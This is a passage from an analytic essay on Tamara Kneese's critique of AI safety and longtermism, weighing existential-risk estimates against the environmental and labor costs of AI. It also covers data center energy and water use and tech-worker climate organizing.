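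Torres worries that longtermists will sacrifice people alive today for a distant paradise. Brennan answers that longtermists debate alarming thought experiments but mostly do what other movements do, such as raising funds and advising governments. Large effective altruist funders also support charities for people alive now, because even someone who thinks the far future matters most will run out of easy ways to improve it. Caring about future people is part of the ordinary case for climate action, since most of the people climate change will harm haven't been born yet.

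Brennan is less fair in describing Torres as an opponent of technological progress altogether. Torres has written in favor of slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan asks good questions about what would happen to premature babies on ventilators. But someone could reject all of Torres's politics and still think longtermists neglect the climate.

### Why longtermists often put AI first

Brennan thinks the disagreement about climate is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." In Brennan's view, someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry more about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate.

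In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. (Brennan calls the second figure the chance of extinction, which is narrower than what Ord was estimating.) On these estimates, cutting the risk from AI by a tenth would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, while cutting the risk from climate change by a tenth would lower it by a hundredth of a point. A longtermist would then choose climate work only if a dollar spent on it cut climate risk by a proportion about a hundred times as large as the proportion by which a dollar spent on AI work cut AI risk.

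Other longtermists rank the dangers similarly. The philosopher Crary (2023), a critic, reports that they consider AI and engineered pathogens the most probable existential risks. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes a similar ranking in *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggests that climate change would be a serious setback but need not end civilization.

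This ranking leaves out much of what Kneese worries about, because climate change could kill tens of millions of people without being an existential risk in the strict sense. So the philosophy does matter here, at least if the danger from AI is smaller than Ord thinks.

If every AI catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, a 1 in 10 chance of one would mean an expected 800 million deaths. Almost anyone who believed that figure would put AI first, longtermist or not. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for climate change, a strict longtermist would rank the two dangers about equally. Someone who counted only people alive today would expect eight million deaths from AI, and might well expect more from decades of heat, flooding and hunger.

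Kneese doesn't address this reasoning in her talk, give any probabilities or dispute anyone else's. If she meant "existential risk" in the strict sense, her claim would be very hard to reconcile with Ord's numbers. Even if AI were responsible for a tenth of the danger from climate change, its share would be 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of his estimate for AI itself. She more likely means a grave danger to people's lives and homes, which is easier to defend but doesn't contradict Ord.

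His numbers are open to challenge. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point out that people can count how often a coin lands heads but can't count AI catastrophes, so estimates of the risk are personal judgments, however mathematical they look. Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that longtermists favor dangers with short, simple causes. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, which might leave governments unable to cooperate against some later threat. A chain like that is hard to model, as is one in which drought leads to migration and then to war.

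These are good reasons to distrust a ratio of exactly a hundred to one, but they don't show that climate change should come first. Müller and Spielkamp also object that even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs every present concern once someone multiplies it by countless future generations. That is a real problem for strict versions of longtermism. It matters less for people who think the danger is both likely and close, and Brennan says most people who worry about AI think this.

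### What other critics think AI safety neglects

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging company Signal, objected in 2023 when Geoffrey Hinton suggested that the harms Gebru had warned about were less existential than machines outsmarting people. She answered that present harms can be existential for those who suffer them, including poor and insecure workers, and that a rich man may find them less serious because they don't threaten him. Kneese makes a similar argument when she writes of AI's true existential risk, but about the climate rather than discrimination.

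Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are more concerned with exaggeration. The Vocal Fries podcast episode *The AI Con* covers their May 2025 book of the same name, subtitled *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* quotes their description of chatbots as "synthetic text extruding machines". That description is badly out of date as a guide to what AI can do, but Kneese's case doesn't depend on it. If AI works well, people will use more of it, and somebody will have to power and maintain it.

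Alice Crary (2026) objects to effective altruism on grounds of political economy. She argues that it relies on standard neoclassical economics, which treats the economy as separate from ethics and ecology. A philanthropist who thinks this way can do real good with a fortune without ever asking how the business that produced it treats its workers or the land. Crary also warns about philanthropy that launders reputations, as when gas companies advertise their partnerships with conservationists.

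AlgorithmWatch's position is the most conciliatory. Müller and Spielkamp, whose paper cites job listings from August 2025, take long-term risks seriously and say that future people matter. They reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with humanlike general cognitive abilities. If everyone assumes that AGI is coming, they argue, the public can discuss how to align it with human values but not whether to build it. They add that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies because it costs them little in the near term: either the technology stays under control and they profit, or everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. This argument was too simple even then, since an indefinite pause of the kind Yudkowsky wants would cost those companies a great deal.

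Of Müller and Spielkamp's complaints, the closest to Kneese's is that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, never mentions the environmental damage from AI's energy use. The essay's grand challenges include disputes over resources in space and the governance of digital beings.

Kneese differs from these critics mainly in her attention to maintenance. She has compared end-of-life care for people with the disposal of machines, and she treats climate and labor as one problem because the same systems use up both resources and people's work. A chatbot of a dead relative may depend on a data center in a town short of water and on badly paid annotators abroad. Its owner decides how long to keep it running, so Kneese is interested in who can bargain with that owner. One of her examples in the 2024 talk was SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which had raised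 the use of dead actors' likenesses in its negotiations.

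## 2024 to 2026: the environmental and labor costs she puts first

Kneese's essay *AI Impacts Out of Frame* grew out of an October 2024 workshop at the University of Virginia and appeared in *Reimagining AI for Environmental Justice and Creativity* (2025), a collection edited by Jess Reia, MC Forelle and Yingchong Wang. It is about environmental justice, or who bears environmental harm and who has a say in decisions about it. Kneese lists harms that a company's energy and water figures leave out, such as noise, lost farmland, higher utility bills and asthma from polluted air.

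In the essay, Kneese complains that "high-level frameworks for AI risk management and safety" tend to ignore environmental and labor harms and replace conversations with the people who live with them. She says testing a model for bias reveals little about the exploited workers and damaged land in its supply chain. She also accuses tech companies of "relying on speculative fantasy instead of tangible existing harms" when they claim that AI will help solve climate change. Critics of AI safety usually call extinction speculative, but the essay doesn't mention extinction, and Kneese uses the word for a promised benefit.

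### What a safety framework covers

In *The Cloud is Dead, Deadly, and Haunted* (2025), Kneese cites the frameworks of NIST, the American standards agency, as an example. Her criticism is too strong for NIST's January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. That framework classifies environmental damage as a harm and recommends that organizations assess and document their models' environmental impact. A July 2024 companion document on generative AI lists environmental impacts among twelve risks and suggests estimating energy and water use.

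But the framework is voluntary, and its environmental items mostly cover the resources a model uses. A company could complete all of them without speaking to anyone who lives beside its data center. Kneese is right about that gap. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to climate change from the framework, which would widen the gap.

### Counting a chip's whole life

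Kneese and Meg Young published the article *Carbon Emissions in the Tailpipe of Generative AI* in 2024. In the later essay, Kneese argues that researchers should cover the full life cycle, not only the energy used for training a model and for inference (running the trained model to answer prompts).

A life-cycle assessment has four steps. The analyst first decides what to count and in what unit, for example one AI chip over its working life. Next, the analyst takes an inventory of what goes in and comes out at each stage, including ore, factory chemicals, electricity, cooling water and scrap. The analyst then converts the entries into common units, so that methane from a gas well and carbon dioxide from a power plant both become tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while water and toxic waste have their own units. Finally, the analyst compares the stages and checks how much the result depends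 on guesses.

Kneese worries that the rush to build generative AI shortens the life of hardware, because the emissions from making each chip are then spread over fewer years of use. For example, if making a chip caused 150 kilograms of emissions, that would be 25 kilograms a year over six years of use, but 50 if a better chip made it obsolete after three. The data center's electricity bill would look the same in both cases. The old machines also contain lead and mercury, which can poison the people who take them apart.

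Nobody has good numbers for every stage. MIT's *Explained* notes that the energy needed to make a GPU, the kind of processor most AI runs on, is hard to estimate, though it would be more than a simpler processor requires. An assessment that adds up pollution by the ton also doesn't show which people breathe it.

### How much does a prompt use?

The Star's *Power grab* (2024) gives the two figures that dominated that year's argument about AI's electricity use: a ChatGPT request needed 2.9 watt-hours, about ten times as much as a Google search, and data centers' demand for power could double by 2026.

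The ten-to-one ratio now looks outdated. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical request uses about 0.3 watt-hours. According to ZME Science, that estimate deliberately assumed long answers and inefficient use of the chips. Brainpool's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* reports Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt to its Gemini model. Both figures are close to the old one for a Google search.

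Someone who sends ten prompts a day at 0.3 watt-hours each uses about 1.1 kilowatt-hours a year. An average American home uses that much in less than an hour.

Heavier uses take more energy. ZME Science estimates that a request with about 200 pages of text attached uses almost 40 watt-hours, so ten a day would use about 146 kilowatt-hours a year. A figure for short text questions is also a poor guide to the energy used by AI agents that work on a task for hours.

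Kneese made a bigger mistake about water. In the *Cloud* essay she wrote that one ChatGPT inquiry "consumes a bottle of water, maybe two", though she noted that calculations vary. The Wilson Center gives a similar figure, about 16 ounces for a 100-word email. But The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying an average query uses 0.000085 gallons. That is about a third of a milliliter, so a half-liter bottle would cover about 1,500 queries.

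Altman has an obvious interest in a low number, but MIT's *Explained* cites an estimate of two liters of cooling water per kilowatt-hour. Even at the old figure of 2.9 watt-hours per query, that is only about 6 milliliters. Power plants and chip factories also use water, but probably not enough to bring the total to a bottle. The error also makes readers worry about their own prompts, when Kneese's better evidence is about what companies build.

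### Small prompts and large totals

The forecast of a doubling by 2026 now looks several years too early. Data centers worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency figure that Brainpool cites (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* cites a later United Nations University figure of 448. MIT reports that the energy agency's April 2025 forecast was about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

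Short chats can't account for much of this. If a billion people each sent ten prompts a day at 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, they would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.25% of 448 terawatt-hours. Data centers also store files, stream video, train models and run long jobs for businesses. When computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it, which economists call a rebound effect. If each prompt needs a tenth of the electricity but people and their software send twenty times as many, total use doubles.

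The best recent evidence on American emissions comes from a Harvard study of 403 of the country's largest data centers. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports that these centers used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, more than half of it from fossil fuels. Generating that electricity emitted 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, more than Denmark emits.

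The estimate is less certain than the headlines suggest, because companies disclose so little that the researchers had to model much of it. In an earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) put the total for the same number of centers at more than 52 million tons. They found that the centers' electricity was 52 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour. The published version halved the estimated emissions, and its totals work out at about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is below that average.

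The draft equated its 52 million tons with 1.1 percent of American emissions, so the published figure would be about half a percent, and not all of that comes from AI. That is weak support for calling climate change AI's true existential risk, as Kneese did in her 2024 talk. Her case is stronger if she means the industry's future emissions. Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues expect AI servers in the United States to add 24 to 44 million tons a year (*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, 2025). Feldscher warns of hundreds of millions of tons in the coming years as companies build gas plants to run new data centers (*Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, 2026).

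The evidence best supports Kneese on local effects. About half of the emissions in the Harvard study came from Virginia, Iowa and Ohio, according to Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026). The economist Tony Harding, in Georgia Tech's *Economist Probes the Energy Costs of the AI Boom*, estimates that productivity gains from AI may raise American energy use by only about 0.03 percent a year but calls the impacts "highly uneven". Lauren Bridges, another contributor to the Virginia collection, writes that West London stopped approving dense new housing in 2023 because data centers had already reserved the power.

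Some towns want data centers anyway. Pfeiffer, Larson and Yu (2026) interviewed Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, for *The case for data centers*. He expects a data center to lower local taxes and bring in revenue. He may well be right, but a family living next to the backup generators may still be worse off.

### Is the alarm about AI's footprint a distraction?

Jonathan Colmer, an economist at the University of Virginia, makes the distraction argument against the environmental critics. In an essay just before Pasek's and Kneese's in the collection, he writes that eye-catching numbers about AI "misdirect attention from more costly activities", obscure gains in efficiency and leave out benefits. Nearly everything people produce or consume has environmental costs that its price doesn't include. He would have governments include those costs in the price of energy and water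 for everyone, rather than single out AI.

As evidence, Colmer said data centers had stayed at about 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use while internet traffic grew 25-fold. He says modern AI chips use 99 percent less power than a 2008 model for the same calculations.

Anne Pasek, who studies energy politics at Trent University, thinks regulators should give more weight to harms they can already measure than to benefits that may never come. Microsoft's emissions had risen about 30 percent since 2020 as it built data centers, and Ireland's data centers were on track to use a third of the country's electricity. She doubts efficiency gains will help, because chips may not keep improving for much longer and cheaper computing increases demand.

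Later evidence supports Pasek on total electricity use. Borenstein and McDermott cite a report by the advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation, which found that the biggest tech companies' electricity consumption rose 240 percent between 2022 and 2025. But Pasek was too pessimistic about efficiency, since Google reports that its energy use per prompt fell 33-fold in a single year.

Colmer is right that some of the alarm is careless. One widely shared headline said planned data centers would emit as much CO2 as 24 million cars, which The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* traces to a misreading of Xiao and colleagues. A typical American car emits about 4.6 tons a year, so their range equals the emissions of roughly 5 to 10 million cars. Colmer's remedy, a carbon price, would also do a lot for the climate, but it wouldn't give residents a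 vote on where the generators go, which Kneese would also want.

### Will AI pay back its emissions?

If AI cuts emissions elsewhere by more than it causes, the complaint about its carbon footprint is much weaker. Al Gore believes it will. He told Borenstein and McDermott that the economist Nicholas Stern expects advanced AI to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6 to 9 percent by 2030, through more efficient use of materials and energy. Six percent of global emissions is about 3 billion tons a year. MIT cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that fossil-fueled growth in data centers' electricity use would add about 220 million tons. Even a tenth of the savings Stern expects would be more than that.

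Forecast savings may not happen, though, and the evidence behind such claims is often poor. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, audited claims about AI's climate benefits and found that only 26 percent cited published academic research, while 36 percent cited nothing. Most of the claims were about older, narrower machine learning, such as image classifiers, which uses far less energy than generative AI. A company shouldn't use the benefits of a small forecasting model to justify building a gas plant to power chatbots. But a claim without a citation can still be true, and Colmer points to existing uses in running power grids and monitoring conservation.

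AI also helps oil and gas producers. Common Dreams cites an estimate by the consultancy Rystad Energy that AI and other digital tools would create close to $500 billion in value for them between 2026 and 2030, partly by increasing production. An assessment that credits AI with a cleaner grid should also count that extra production.

"Speculative fantasy" is therefore too dismissive of the benefits, but it fairly describes how some companies use them. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, the United Nations climate chief Simon Stiell made Kneese's point in milder terms. "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now," he said, as the hosts launched a voluntary pledge to run data centers on clean power and disclose more about their energy and water use.

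### Workers who tried to redirect their companies

Kneese doesn't expect pledges to do much by themselves. In Part II of her 2023 report for the AI Now Institute, she looks for precedents in which workers tried to change what a company made or how it was made.

In the 1970s, employees of Lucas Aerospace in Britain, which made parts for fighter aircraft, faced layoffs. They wrote a plan of more than 200 pages with 150 ideas for socially useful products, including wind turbines and a battery-driven car. The company never carried it out. Kneese values the plan because it inspired workers elsewhere, but it also shows that employees can be right about a technology and still fail to get it built if they don't control investment.

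The Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition began when residents organized after Fairchild Semiconductor contaminated drinking water in South San Jose with a solvent used to clean microchips. They joined forces with people campaigning for the immigrant women who made the chips, some of whom developed cancer. By 1996 the coalition was asking for less toxic production, health and safety education, work with local communities and a life-cycle approach. Kneese recommends much the same for AI, along with more support for employee-led movements and an analysis that starts from the Global South.

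She says less about what data workers earn. In *Cloud* she calls them "poorly paid, often traumatized". *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, which is evidence for both descriptions. Part II is mostly about how such workers could find each other and get help from better-paid colleagues. It gives Amazon as an example of how risky that help can be.

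### Amazon Employees for Climate Justice

Kneese returned to better-paid workers in *Turning the Tide* (December 2025), based on 12 months of research with tech workers who care about the climate. In Data & Society's *Climate-Conscious Tech Workers* (2025), a public conversation about the report, she said she had interviewed people at large companies, including Microsoft and Google DeepMind, people at startups, and many who had left the industry disillusioned. Such interviews can help explain how sustainability projects fail inside companies, but they can't show how often this happens, especially when so many of the interviewees had already given up.

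Her main finding is a contrast between a "lab mindset" of relying on measurement, efficiency and innovation and an "organizer mindset" of using inside knowledge to press for social change. She says workers often start with the lab mindset because managers reward numbers, then change their approach when they find that good measurements don't give them the power to stop a model's launch.

Eliza Pan, a co-founder of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, said this happened to her. She tried to get her team to track carbon in its regular reports, but her colleagues had no time because managers judged them on other things. A group of employees who wanted to make climate part of their jobs became an official "sustainability ambassadors" program, which taught people to sort their trash. So she and others started organizing without the company's approval.

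More than 8,000 Amazon workers signed their open letter in 2019. That September, with a walkout planned, Amazon announced its Climate Pledge to reach net zero by 2040. Pan counts the pledge as a victory, and the timing supports her, though Amazon might have made it without pressure from workers.

Kneese's 2023 report describes what happened to two other founders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa. Amazon disciplined them and threatened to fire them after the climate strike, but didn't do so until the group had organized in solidarity with low-wage workers. Kneese concludes that companies may tolerate climate activism that improves their image, while solidarity between office and warehouse workers threatens profits. That is plausible, but the earlier threats suggest that Amazon didn't tolerate the climate activism very well either.

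Pan said in December 2025 that Amazon was going backwards on the pledge. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* calculates that Amazon Web Services emits more greenhouse gas than any other data center operator. Just over 1,000 of Amazon's corporate workers signed the group's new letter against the company's AI expansion, far fewer than in 2019. Pan blamed the drop on layoffs, the vulnerability of people on visas and new moderators who flag anything on internal email lists that looks like organizing.

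In the same conversation, Kneese gave another reason, which is that she thinks executives want AI to replace well-paid coders, partly to discipline the rest. If they succeed, her strategy will be much weaker, since engineers have had leverage over their employers mainly because they were expensive to replace. She also suggested that some billionaires have given up on the climate and hope to "flee to Mars or something". She had made similar remarks about escaping the planet earlier, and she gave no more evidence this time.

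### From company offices to host towns

Since then Kneese has put more effort into the places that host data centers. She and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University had already set out a policy plan in 2025. According to the university's summary, the plan would require data center operators to measure and report their impacts. NIST would set up an independent consortium to develop ways of evaluating wider effects, such as illness from polluted air, with the public involved at every stage. Governments would reward projects that bring concrete benefits to a community.

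The plan is in slight tension with her criticism of the lab mindset, since most of it is about measurement. Unlike the approach she criticizes, though, regulators could compel companies to report, and residents would help decide what to measure. The plan is also friendlier to the industry than her talks. One of its goals is to reduce state and local opposition to data centers, while in December she encouraged tech workers to form coalitions with the communities fighting those centers.

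Her recent work tries to involve those communities directly. Kneese led a project with Reia and the historian Mar Hicks on assessing AI's environmental impacts through participatory methods, funded by a National Science Foundation planning grant. The UVA Environmental Institute says her current fellowship builds on this work. Kneese mentions pilot studies in Virginia and California, and she and her colleagues plan workshops and a playbook for host towns.

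A playbook could help one town get a better deal or refuse a data center altogether, but leave another town with the problem. Kneese raised this risk in the December conversation, saying that as opposition grows in the United States, companies will build in places with less political and economic power. She named Mexico, Chile and Argentina as countries where data centers were already going up. She therefore wants the campaigns to be transnational, though a town council in Virginia has no authority over a site in Chile.
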